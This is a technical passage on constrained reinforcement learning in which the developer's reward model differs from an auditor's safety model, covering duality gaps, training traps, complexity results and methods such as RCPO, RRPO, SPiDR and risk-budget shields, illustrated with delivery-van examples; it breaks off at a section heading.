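At least one optimal policy randomises in at most one state. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints, and this one has one constraint per state plus one for the cost. Each visited state needs a positive variable, which leaves at most one extra for mixing two actions in a single state. The fleet has only one state, so its policy mixes there, sending 4/9 of trips on the fast road.

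The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price on cost. Instead of imposing the bound, the developer subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and maximises what is left. For the fleet, a fast trip is then worth $10-0.01\lambda$ and a slow one $6-0.001\lambda$. If one adds back $0.005\lambda$ for the cost that the bound allows, the best achievable value is

$$g(\lambda)=\max\{10-0.005\lambda,\ \ 6+0.004\lambda\}$$

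For every $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least as high as the reward of any policy that meets the bound, because the penalty for such a policy's risk never exceeds the credit it receives. The minimum of $g$ is 7.78, at $\lambda\approx444$, where the two roads have equal value. The best permitted policy earns exactly this reward. This $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the best reward falls as the bound tightens, so moving the bound from 0.5% to 0.4% would lower the reward by about 0.44 per trip.

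Finding the lowest ceiling is the *dual problem*, and the match between the two answers is *strong duality*. A plot of each policy's reward against its cost shows why strong duality holds with one model. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also possible. Cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so the points on the plot form a convex set too. A straight line can then touch the set at the best permitted point without cutting through it, and the slope of that line is the price.

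With one model and a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is just another reward, so the developer can solve an ordinary Markov decision process. But the right $\lambda$ doesn't determine the right policy. At $\lambda = 444$ every mixture of the two roads is equally good, just below it every van should take the fast road, and just above it every van should take the slow one. A method that adjusts $\lambda$ by trial will therefore swing between the two roads, and the developer has to average the results. With one model, averaging the occupancy measures gives the correct mixture.

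### Two models: one policy, two occupancy measures

Now let the developer calculate the reward on its own model again. The same policy visits states with different frequencies under the two models, so there are two occupancy measures, $x_D$ and $x_A$, each with its own bookkeeping equations. They must also describe the same policy. In every state, the share of visits on which the system takes each action has to agree:

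$$x_D(s,a)\sum_{a'}x_A(s,a')=x_A(s,a)\sum_{a'}x_D(s,a')$$

This condition multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. Leaving it out would restore the linear programme, but the solution would be useless because $x_A$ could come from a cautious policy and $x_D$ from a bold one.

The difficulty arises when the two models disagree about transition probabilities. If they share the same transition probabilities and differ only in the cost they attach to each action, then $x_D=x_A$ and the problem remains a linear programme, as it does for the fleet. The developer therefore avoids most of the difficulties described below if the auditor can express its disagreement as a different cost, such as a higher chance of damage each time a van drives too close.

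*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which strong duality fails. The example can be illustrated with a delivery van. Each day the van is either out delivering, which earns 1, or in the workshop for a safety inspection, which earns nothing. On each delivery day, the software decides whether to book an inspection for the next day. The workshop has room 75% of the time under the developer's model and 25% under the auditor's. After a day in the workshop, the van always goes back to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and the van starts on a delivery day.

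Let $q$ be the share of delivery days on which the software books. On the developer's model the van goes to the workshop next with probability $u=0.75q$, so its discounted reward satisfies

$$J_D=1+0.5\big[(1-u)J_D+u\times0.5\,J_D\big]$$

Solving this, and doing the same for the discounted number of inspections $I_A$ on the auditor's model, gives

$$J_D(q)=\frac{16}{8+3q},\qquad I_A(q)=\frac{2q}{8+q}$$

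The auditor requires $I_A\ge1/9$, which is equivalent to a bound on days without an inspection because the discounted days always add up to 2.

| Share of delivery days with a booking | Reward, developer's model | Inspections, auditor's model | Reward plus 27/11 per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 8/17 | 1.700 | 0.111 | 1.973 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 2.000 |

The best memoryless policy that meets the auditor's bound books an inspection on 8/17 of delivery days and earns 1.7. The multiplier is a bonus per inspection, and a bonus of 27/11, or about 2.45, gives the lowest ceiling on earnings, $2-\tfrac{27}{11}\times\tfrac19\approx1.727$. The difference between this ceiling and the 1.7 earned is the *duality gap*, which is 3/110, or about 0.027.

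The gap is less than 2% of the reward, but its effect on training can be larger. No bonus makes 8/17 the best choice. The best policy never books if the bonus is below 27/11 and always books if it is above. Always booking passes the audit but earns 1.455, 14% less than the developer could have had.

Averaging no longer fixes this. The average of the occupancy measures for "never book" and "always book" corresponds to booking on 8/17 of delivery days on the auditor's model, but on 8/19 of them on the developer's. Achieving the value of 1.727 would require the van to book less often on the developer's model than on the auditor's, which no memoryless policy can do. If both figures had come from one model, reward and inspections would always have added up to 2, so the points would have formed a straight line and there would have been no gap.

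Ma and colleagues set the requirement in their example at 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy can reach more than 2/9 on the auditor's side, so the problem as printed has no solution. Changing the requirement to 1/9 makes the example work.

The example is presented as a robust problem, in which the chance of finding room can be anything from 25% to 75% and each quantity is evaluated at the chance that is worst for it. Under every policy, reward is worst when the chance is 75% and inspections are worst when it is 25%. The example is therefore also a plain two-model problem, and its duality gap is direct evidence about the audit setting.

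### Where training gets stuck

Most training methods start from one policy and repeatedly make small changes to it in the direction that improves the total, rather than comparing all policies for a given weight on the constraint. This is called following the gradient. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it reaches the best policy if the system has some chance of starting in every state, but with two models it can stop before reaching the best policy.

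Suppose the bonus in the workshop example is 2.3 per inspection. Never booking is then worth 2, slightly more than always booking, which is worth about 1.966. But the total dips between the two, so a method that starts with bookings on more than about 61% of delivery days will climb to "always book" and stay there. The same thing can happen at any bonus between about 2.01 and 3.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that this kind of trap exists for every discount factor. Their problem is to minimise one cost while keeping another within a limit, with each cost measured in whichever of two models, $P_1$ or $P_2$, makes it higher. Whether the policy always takes action $a_1$ or always takes $a_2$, the objective cost is higher in $P_1$ and the constraint cost is higher in $P_2$. Starting from "always $a_2$", a small shift towards $a_1$ lowers the objective cost in $P_1$ but raises the constraint cost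 in $P_2$ by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so the method stays at "always $a_2$", although switching to $a_1$ everywhere would lower the total.

The cancelling alone makes "always $a_2$" a flat spot. A small parameter $\delta$ in the example then tilts the balance towards $a_2$ and turns the flat spot into a genuine local minimum. Kitamura and colleagues plot this for $\gamma=0.4$, $\delta=0.09$ and a multiplier of 1. For that discount factor, their theorem guarantees an example in which the trapped policy is worse than the best one by at least

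$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}=0.125$$

where neither discounted cost can exceed 1.67. They also show that, for some limits, the trap appears at exactly the multiplier that solves the dual problem, so a better choice of price would not avoid it.

Kitamura and colleagues proposed the *epigraph form*, which replaces the weight on the constraint with a target reward. In the workshop example, the developer picks a target $y$ and trains to raise the smaller of two margins, $J_D-y$ and $I_A-1/9$. If the smaller margin can reach zero, the target is achievable and the developer raises it. Otherwise, the developer lowers it. Halving the range of possible targets each time leads quickly to 1.7, with bookings on 8/17 of delivery days. The method always works on the smaller margin, so it never adds the two gradients. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that it was guaranteed to find a nearly optimal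 policy.

They have since withdrawn that guarantee in an erratum. Rewriting the problem in terms of a target is still valid, but their proof that training cannot get stuck while raising the smaller margin was wrong. It relied on a swap that fails in a simple game. One player chooses $-1$ or $1$, an opponent chooses any number between $-1$ and $1$, and the opponent receives the product. The opponent can always get 1. If the first player may also choose averages of $-1$ and $1$, it can choose 0, and the opponent gets 0. In training, the two choices correspond to two gradients. Both gradients may be well away from zero, but where the margins are equal, some average of them can be zero.

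The erratum refers to a later paper that shares its first author. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, construct a problem with three states, two actions and two models in which the failure occurs. The aim is to minimise a single cost in the worse of the two models, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking the first action gives a cost of 0.1 and always taking the second gives 0.505, yet the second policy is a strict local minimum. If a method starts at the second policy and its step size $\eta$ is small enough, no action probability ever moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

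This counterexample applies directly to an audit. Suppose the cost in one model is the developer's objective, the cost in the other is the auditor's constraint, and the target equals the limit. The epigraph method then tries to reduce the larger of the two costs. The method found good policies in the 2024 experiments, and a developer may reasonably try it, but nobody has proved that it works in general.

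In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues also identified conditions under which gradient methods succeed. One is that each policy has a single worst set of transition probabilities. This condition holds when several conflicting costs share one transition model, which gives an auditor another reason to express its disagreement through the costs where it can.

### How hard the search can be

A trap that defeats one kind of method may not defeat a cleverer one. Complexity theorists address this by showing that an efficient method for one problem could also be used to solve efficiently another that is thought to be intractable. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it could be used to solve efficiently every problem whose answers are easy to check. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

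Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, proves a result of this kind for a single policy that has to do well on average across several models. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables and specifies a value, true or false, for each. The question is whether one assignment of values to all the variables matches at least one specified value in every clause.

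Brown turns each variable into a state and each clause into six models. The action in a state sets that variable to true or false. In each model, the system passes through the states for one clause's three variables and earns 1 as soon as it reaches a variable whose value satisfies the clause. The same policy is used in every model, so it earns 1 in all of them only if it encodes a solution to the whole puzzle. The policy may act differently at different times, so it could give a variable one value at step 1 and another at step 2. To prevent this, each of a clause's six models puts the three variables in a different order. The problem is NP-complete even with only three steps, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check.

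Even an approximately optimal policy can be hard to find. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost over a finite set of models is within $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ of the lowest possible. With $\gamma=0.9$, this margin is about 3.6, while the total cost is at most 10. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, a single worst-case cost is easy to minimise, but even deciding whether any policy satisfies several worst-case limits at once is NP-hard.

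Two further results show that problems with worst-case sets can be computationally hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that optimising over memoryless policies that do not randomise is NP-hard, and that allowing them to randomise can create local minima that are not global. It proves this for problems with a fixed number of stages. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even evaluating one given policy is NP-hard for certain uncertainty sets in which a few shared factors determine all the probabilities.

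An audit with one reward model and one cost model is easier in two respects. Evaluating a policy only requires solving one set of linear equations on each model. And if the system can observe the state, finding the safest policy on the auditor's model only means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so both parties can quickly find out whether any policy passes. Finding the policy that earns the most reward while passing is harder. If training gets stuck at a passing policy that earns less, the developer loses money without making anybody less safe.

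How hard that remaining part is depends on a connection with worst-case problems. Some policy earns at least $R$ on the developer's model and stays within the bound on the auditor's exactly when

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min\{\,J_D(\pi)-R,\ \ d-C_A(\pi)\,\}\ge0$$

This is a worst-case problem with two environments, each with its own reward. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study such problems with any finite number of environments, a fixed number of steps and possibly hidden states. In a *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, the system sees only clues about its state.

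For policies that look only at the latest observation and the time, the problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Polynomials arise because expected reward and expected cost are polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. For full-memory policies, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. $\exists\mathbb{R}$ lies between NP and PSPACE. If every model has deterministic transitions and observations, the full-memory problem is only NP-complete.

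The published results therefore bear on the two-model problem to different degrees:

| Source | Problem shown to be hard | What carries over to one reward model and one cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Average reward over six models per clause | No hardness, because the number of models grows with the puzzle |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2026 | Worst case over a finite set of models, or several costs over a rectangular set | No hardness directly, because the theorems do not fix the number of models or costs |
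| Bovy and colleagues, latest observation and time only | Worst case over any finite number of environments | The problem is no harder than $\exists\mathbb{R}$ |
| Bovy and colleagues, full memory | Worst case over any finite number of environments | The problem is no harder than PSPACE, and is that hard if the auditor's model has hidden states |

An auditor's model could realistically include hidden states. If it includes ice that the vans cannot detect, for example, it is a POMDP even without the developer's model. Deciding whether any full-memory policy meets the bound over a fixed number of steps is then PSPACE-complete, even ignoring the developer's reward, and the safest policies are no longer easy to find. In that case, much of the difficulty comes from the hidden hazard and only some of it from the second model.

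These theorems do not settle whether a fast method exists when states are visible and there are exactly two models. The duality gap and the traps still occur in that case, but they only cause particular methods to fail. All hardness results also concern the worst instances, and a developer's actual problem may be much easier.

### Full memory and a hidden model

Multipliers become exact again if the developer may use a larger class of policies. Suppose the firm draws one of two policies for each van at the start, taking $\pi_1$ with probability $w$, and the van then keeps to it. The expected reward and cost are

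$$w\,J_D(\pi_1)+(1-w)\,J_D(\pi_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\,C_A(\pi_1)+(1-w)\,C_A(\pi_2)$$

because the draw has nothing to do with which model is right. Any point on the line between two achievable points is now achievable too, so the set of possible pairs of reward and cost is convex. The argument that made the price exact with one model applies again.

In the workshop example, half the vans would never book and half would always book. On average, each van would earn 1.727 and have 1/9 of an inspection on the auditor's model, which closes the gap. If the draw were repeated every day instead, the vans would book on half of their delivery days and earn 1.684, less than the 1.7 of the best memoryless policy.

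A van that keeps to its draw has to remember it, so its policy is no longer memoryless. Bovy and colleagues use the standard result that, over a fixed number of steps, a random choice among policies is equivalent to a single full-memory policy that can randomise at each step. Here, that policy is to toss a coin on the first delivery day and repeat the same decision on every later one.

An auditor may object to this result because half the vans are never inspected. The fleet passes only because the requirement is an average, which is also what let the clustered policy drive too close throughout one shift in a hundred. If the auditor wants every van inspected, the requirement has to apply to each van after the draw, and this mixture then fails.

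The larger class of policies also makes the problem harder to solve at each value of $\lambda$. The developer has to maximise $J_D(\pi)-\lambda C_A(\pi)$, where the first term is computed under the developer's model and the second under the auditor's. One can picture a coin toss, made before the start, that decides whether the system runs in the developer's model and collects reward or runs in the auditor's model and incurs cost. The system sees the state but not the result of the toss. Each step gives it evidence about the result, so the best action can depend on the whole history.

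With two models, the useful part of that history is small. Let $u$ and $v$ be the probabilities that the developer's and auditor's models assign to the transitions so far. The best total from here on satisfies

$$W(s,u,v)=\max_a\Big\{u\,r(s,a)-\lambda v\,c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}W\big(s',\,u\,p_D(s'\mid s,a),\,v\,p_A(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Multiplying $u$ and $v$ by the same positive number multiplies $W$ by that number and leaves the best action unchanged. The best action therefore depends on $u$ and $v$ only through the ratio $u/v$, which is the odds of the developer's model against the auditor's. For a given Lagrange multiplier, a full-memory policy has to track only the current state and this ratio, plus the time if the task has a fixed length.

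In the workshop example, each successful booking multiplies the odds by 3 and each refusal divides them by 3, so a policy only needs to track the number of successful bookings minus the number of refusals. Policies that use this information can earn at least 1.76 and still pass, because they become less cautious once the evidence points away from the auditor's model.

In larger problems the transitions have many different odds, and the number of values that $u/v$ can take may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Bovy and colleagues note that the exact problem is undecidable for POMDPs with discounted rewards and no time limit, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A developer can cut off a discounted problem after enough steps and lose very little, but still has to solve the shortened problem.

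Some researchers avoid this by giving up the memory again. A *multi-model MDP* has several models, each with a weight, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest weighted average reward. If the penalty per unit of cost is fixed, the auditor's problem is a multi-model MDP with two equally weighted models. The policy earns reward under one and is penalised for cost under the other. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, look for policies that depend only on the state and the time, which they consider easier to understand and deploy.

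An earlier method worked backwards from the last step and used the original weights throughout. Su and Petrik point out that keeping the original weights is a mistake, because being in a certain state is evidence about which model is right. If vans reach the workshop three times as often under one model as under the other, that model should count for more in decisions made there. For each model, their method calculates the joint probability that the model is the true one and that the system is in a given state at a given time. It then uses these probabilities as weights to improve the policy one step at a time. No round makes the policy worse, but the method guarantees only a local maximum, and the general problem is NP-hard.

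Solving the full-memory problem is useful even to a developer who intends to deploy a simpler policy. For any value of the Lagrange multiplier, the solution gives an upper limit on the reward of every policy that passes, with or without memory. If a memoryless policy that passes comes close to this limit, little reward is left to gain. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the search may have stopped at a poor policy or the extra reward may be available only to policies with memory.

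## Training methods in use and how well they work

Developers who face a two-model problem use training methods that often find a good policy but are not guaranteed to find the best one. The auditor checks the finished policy anyway, so a proof about a training method mainly helps the developer. The exception is a system that learns while deployed. It has no finished policy to check, so the training method itself has to keep it safe.

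### Raising reward, then repairing violations

In 2024 Sun and colleagues introduced robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), for which the auditor has to supply an uncertainty set. It improves a policy in small rounds of two steps:

$$\pi'=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_r}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[D(\pi,\pi_k)]\le\delta$$
$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_r}[D(\pi,\pi')]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat C_{p_c}(\pi)\le d$$

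Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $p_r$ is the model in the set on which its reward is lowest, and $p_c$ is the one on which its cost is highest. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward an action yields than the policy's average action. $D$ measures how much two policies differ in a state, and $\hat C$ estimates cost accurately only near $\pi_k$. The first step raises reward without regard to safety, and the second finds the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. An earlier method combined the two steps and could get stuck when no small change to the policy could fix a violation.

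A developer could use its own model as $p_r$ and the auditor's as $p_c$, and would then not need to search for worst cases. However, RCPO measures the size of each policy change by how often the policy visits each state under $p_r$, so a change that looks small on the developer's model can be large in states that the policy visits mostly under the auditor's. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the violation in each round that shrinks as $\delta$ shrinks but grows with the largest ratio between visit frequencies under different models.

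In tests on three small problems, with five runs each, RCPO always met the safety limit. On a gambling problem and an icy grid, none of the four other methods did, and on the gambling problem RCPO earned nearly as much reward as a robust method with no safety limit. On the third problem, all five methods met the limit. Sun and colleagues also trained neural networks on a simulated collecting task with added random noise. RCPO earned far more reward than three methods that ignore model mismatch, and its trained policy met the limit. That test included no other robust method, so it supports planning for mismatch more than it supports RCPO in particular.

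Ma and colleagues, whose two-state example was the basis for the workshop problem, do without a price on cost because of the duality gap. Their Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) evaluates reward and safety separately, each on the model that is worst for it, and then does one of three things:

- If the policy misses a safety requirement by more than a set tolerance, RRPO improves safety.
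- If the policy is safe enough but earns less than the current target, again allowing for the tolerance, RRPO raises reward.
- Otherwise RRPO saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

To improve either quantity, RRPO makes actions with a high value $Q$ for that quantity more likely:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As printed, the algorithm changes the target but not the policy when it saves one. With exact evaluation it would therefore stop at the first policy it saved. A working version also has to take a reward step at that point, or set the target slightly higher.

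With that repair, RRPO avoids the trap in the workshop problem. If the software starts by booking an inspection on every delivery day, the van has more inspections than it needs, so RRPO raises reward by booking less often. Once inspections fall too far below the minimum of 1/9, RRPO books more often again and ends up near the best booking share, 8/17. Reward alone always rises as bookings fall, and inspections alone always rise with bookings, so a method that improves one at a time is not affected by the dip in their weighted total.

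Ma and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the policy's reward falls short of the best by at most about $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus an error proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More training cannot remove this error. The safety tolerance includes a similar term. Their first version left out $c$, and they corrected it after a public review discussion exposed a mistake in the proof. In the workshop problem $c$ is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees little there, although the method does well.

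In the first experiment, on a small grid, RRPO learned a longer route that stays safe on slippery ground, while a non-robust version took the shortest route. In the second, a simulated car on a hill had a speed limit, and RRPO broke the limit much less than the non-robust version when gravity was 20% stronger than in training. The most informative experiment compared RRPO with two other robust methods on a simulated running robot with an energy limit. The method trained without the limit earned the most reward but used too much energy. RRPO earned more reward than the other method, which penalizes energy use.

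### A surcharge for model mismatch

Searching for worst cases requires changes throughout a developer's training software. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, changes only the cost. If a policy trains on a simulator $\hat p$ and then runs in the real world, its real cost stays within the limit provided that it meets the limit in simulation with the higher cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,L\,W(s,a)$$

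$W(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, measured by how far probability must move to turn one into the other. $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The surcharge printed by As and colleagues has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is still safe but makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

Nobody can compute $W$ for the real world in advance, so SPiDR uses a substitute. It repeats each simulated step in several randomised copies of the simulator, adds up the variances of the predicted next states, and applies a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the penalty is highest when the pole is nearly upright, where small differences lead to very different outcomes. The extra copies add little to training time, and in three of the simulated tasks, eight copies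 were enough to keep the policies within their limits.

The safety theorem applies to the exact penalty. To use the variance instead, As and colleagues need further assumptions, including that the real world is close to the average of the simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same hazard, the simulators agree and the variance does not reveal it. The variance also includes ordinary chance. Suppose half the simulators have an accident rate of 0.1% on the fast road and half have 1%. The outcomes then vary exactly as much as if every simulator had a rate of 0.55%, so the variance cannot reveal the disagreement. The method is better suited to robots, whose simulators are often nearly deterministic.

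In an audit, the developer can do better than this substitute. With the auditor's model in place of the real world, both models are available and the developer can compute $W$. In the workshop problem, let each day without an inspection cost 1. At least 1/9 of an inspection then means a discounted cost of at most 17/9. The chance that the workshop has room differs by 0.5 between the models, and on the auditor's model a delivery day leads to at most 1 more unit of cost than a day in the workshop. With $\gamma=0.5$, the surcharge is $0.5\times0.5\times1=0.25$ per booking. If $q$ is the share of delivery days with a booking, the developer's condition on its own model is

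$$\frac{16}{8+3q}\,(1+0.25\,q)\le\frac{17}{9}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\ge\frac{8}{15}$$

Booking on 8/15 of delivery days earns 1.667, about 2% less than the best memoryless policy, and gives 1/8 of an inspection on the auditor's model, so it passes. The developer accepts this loss so that the problem is again an ordinary constrained MDP, which a linear programme can solve. On long tasks the loss may be much larger, because one difference between the models can affect costs for thousands of steps and $L$ has to cover all of them.

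As and colleagues tested SPiDR, the variance version, on two real machines after training only in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation, which bounds only the average cost over many simulators, met the limits in simulation but broke them badly on both machines. SPiDR met the limits on both. It also earned more reward on the car, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target, and about the same reward on the walking robot.

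The tests on real machines were small, with five trials on the car and ten on the walking robot. SPiDR completed all ten walking-robot trials without a fall, but so few trials cannot rule out a fall rate of about 26%. A robust method called RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, but it had trained on a single simulator with default settings. As and colleagues also used the real machines to choose $\lambda$, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost approached the limit. If the starting value is high enough, even the first run is safe, but finding a value that gives good reward requires test runs on the real machine.

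One of the simulated tests is closer to an audit, because the researchers trained a race-car policy on a simplified model of the car and then ran it on a more realistic one with tyre forces and motor dynamics. Of the four methods tested, only SPiDR met the limit. Domain randomisation still failed when the researchers widened the range of throttle strengths. On the real car, they also tried tightening the limit during training, but the car was still unsafe even with a limit of zero. Their training method could not meet that limit, so the result is weak evidence against tightening.

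### Shields from the auditor's model

A *shield* blocks actions that are too dangerous according to a given model. The auditor can compute one without knowing the system's rewards or how the developer trains it. The simplest shield sets a maximum risk for each action. If the safety constraint limits the total risk over a whole run, this shield reduces reward unnecessarily, because the system can never take one larger risk and be careful afterwards.

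Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the system a risk budget instead. For each state $s$, their method first computes $\beta(s)$, the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from there. The usual calculation approaches this number from below and could make a dangerous state look safe, so they use algorithms that give an upper bound. The system starts with a budget $q$ equal to the permitted probability of failure. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a new budget $q'(s')$ for every possible next state, such that

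$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p_A(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q,\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

In a failure state $\beta$ is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The budget never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale certificate that the system builds as it runs. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most the starting budget, no matter how badly the system has learned to use that budget.

Suppose a van makes two trips and the auditor allows a 1.5% chance of an accident over both. If the van takes the fast road first, the rule on the auditor's model is

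$$0.01\times1+0.99\,q'\le0.015$$

and the van has a budget of about 0.505% for the second trip. It can then take the fast road with a probability of 45%. A shield that allowed at most 0.75% for each road choice would block the fast road on both trips.

The developer can train the system with any reinforcement learning method inside the shield, using its own simulator and rewards, because the rules for the budget contain only the auditor's probabilities. It can also change the rewards later without a new shield. The shield has to stay in place when the system is deployed, because the policy depends on the budget. The system must also be able to observe the states in the auditor's model.

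Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that when reward and safety follow the same model, the best policy inside a shield with the exact $\beta$ is also the best of all permitted policies, including those with memory, so the shield loses no reward. With an approximate $\beta$, the loss shrinks as the approximation improves, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit. When reward and safety follow different models, some reward may be lost because the best way to divide the budget can depend on the action taken as well as the state reached.

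Tests of the shield covered six simulated environments, with between 81 and more than 100,000 states and failure limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pac-Man, where the shield's model included the player and the ghost but not the coins. The shielded system stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. Two standard constrained methods also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned a high reward in every environment. The shield slowed learning, especially where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and the system had to find another. Every shield was built from a correct model of the hazards, so the tests do not show what happens when the auditor's model is wrong.

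A safety model can leave out some details, such as the coins in Pac-Man. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives an exact condition for this. Two full states can share one state in the safety model if every action has the same safety cost in both and leads to each state of the safety model with the same probability. In practice, one can keep the variables that affect the safety cost, then the variables that affect those, and so on. For a robot arm that can overheat, it may be enough to record how often the motor has run in the last hour.

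A policy can still use information that the safety model leaves out. Suppose half the fleet's parcels are urgent, and that a fast trip earns 14 with an urgent parcel and 6 with an ordinary one, while a slow trip always earns 6. A policy that ignores urgency can send 4/9 of all trips by the fast road and earns 7.78 on average. A policy that sends 8/9 of the urgent parcels and no ordinary ones by the fast road makes the same number of fast trips and has the same accident rate, but earns 9.56. Simão and colleagues find such policies with a linear programme that has one occupancy measure for the full model and another for the safety model. The occupancy of each safety state is the sum of the occupancies of the full states that share it, and the cost limit applies to these sums.

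This works only if urgent parcels do not themselves change the accident rate, for example by making drivers hurry. The policy's safety also depends on the share of parcels that are urgent, which perhaps only the developer knows. If 80% of parcels were urgent, 71% of trips would use the fast road, and the accident rate under the auditor's model would rise to 0.74%. An auditor should check that share too, or require a policy that ignores urgency. The algorithm of Simão and colleagues learns in the real environment and can switch from a conservative policy to a greedier one. They prove that it stays within the limit while doing so if the safety model is correct.

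### Doing what people expect, within a bound

Researchers who study how robots work with people have met a mirror image of the audit problem. In *explicable planning*, a robot tries to behave as a person expects, even if the person is mistaken about the situation. Suppose a robot has to hand over a box, and the nearest place to put it is beside a cup. The person expects the robot to use that place but has not noticed that the cup is full of water, which could cause an electric shock if it spilled. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, let the robot follow such expectations only within a bound on its own, more accurate model:

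$$\max_\pi V_H^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_R^{\pi}(s)\ge\delta\,V_R^{*}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

$V_H$ is the expected return on the human's model, $V_R$ is the expected return on the robot's, and $V_R^*$ is the highest possible value of $V_R$. Replacing the human's model with the developer's and the robot's with the auditor's gives almost the audit problem. The main difference is that safety is not measured separately from return. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return, so a policy could make up for danger with reward elsewhere. The formula also works only when returns are positive. If the best possible return were −10 and $\delta$ were 0.9, the bound would require a return of at least −9, and even the best policy would fail.

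The method first removes every action that would break the bound even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. This never removes a permitted policy, but the remaining policies can still be unsafe. With $\delta=0.9$, three consecutive actions that each lose 5% of the return all pass this test, but together they can lose about 14%. An older rule avoids this problem by requiring each action to keep a share $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$ of the best return. With $\gamma=0.99$, that share is 99.9%, so the rule excludes many policies that the bound permits.

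Hanni and colleagues instead search the remaining policies. They start with the robot's best policy and change one action at a time, always to an action that is no better on the robot's model. When a policy breaks the bound in any state, they abandon that branch. They prove that the search finds every permitted policy that no other permitted policy beats on the human's model. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion policies, and removing half the actions in every state leaves about a million. For larger problems, they offer a faster search for a single policy and an approximation that groups similar states.

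The search covers only policies that do not randomise, so every van in the fleet would take the slow road, for a reward of 6 instead of 7.78. This restriction may still suit an auditor who measures risk after the random draw.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the proof covers | Main assumptions | Largest test | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, Sun and colleagues | A limited violation in each round, on every model in the set | The method finds nearly the worst models | Simulated collecting task with neural networks | Little on the gambling problem, compared with having no limit |
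| RRPO, Ma and colleagues | Nearly the best reward and nearly the required safety, with an error that grows with the width of the set | Accurate worst-case estimates, and enough visits to every state | Simulated running robot | Some, compared with a robust method that has no limit |
| SPiDR, As and colleagues | The cost limit in the real world, for the exact surcharge | For the variance version, simulators close to reality and a large enough $\lambda$ | Real race car and walking robot | None on the car and little on the walking robot, compared with domain randomisation |
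| Risk-budget shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The failure limit during training and use, on the model supplied | A correct safety model with observable states | Pac-Man, over 100,000 states | None in theory with one model and an exact $\beta$, but slower learning |
| Safe explicable planning, Hanni and colleagues | The bound in every state, on the robot's own model | Both models known, and unsafe behaviour earns little | Simulations and a physical robot | Whatever a random mixture would add |

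The table does not rank the methods, because each team tested its own method on tasks it chose. The proofs also differ in how well they carry over to neural networks. Those for RCPO and RRPO need accurate estimates of worst-case values, which are hard to confirm for a large network, so the good results there are observed rather than proven. SPiDR's success on real robots is also observed rather than proven, since those tests used the variance. The shield's guarantee does not depend on how good the network is, because the shield restricts whatever the network chooses. A shield is therefore the best place to start if the auditor's model has few enough states to list and the system can observe them. For a robot with continuous movements, a surcharge followed by the auditor's own check is more realistic.

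## When a system meets the bound by betting against the auditor's model

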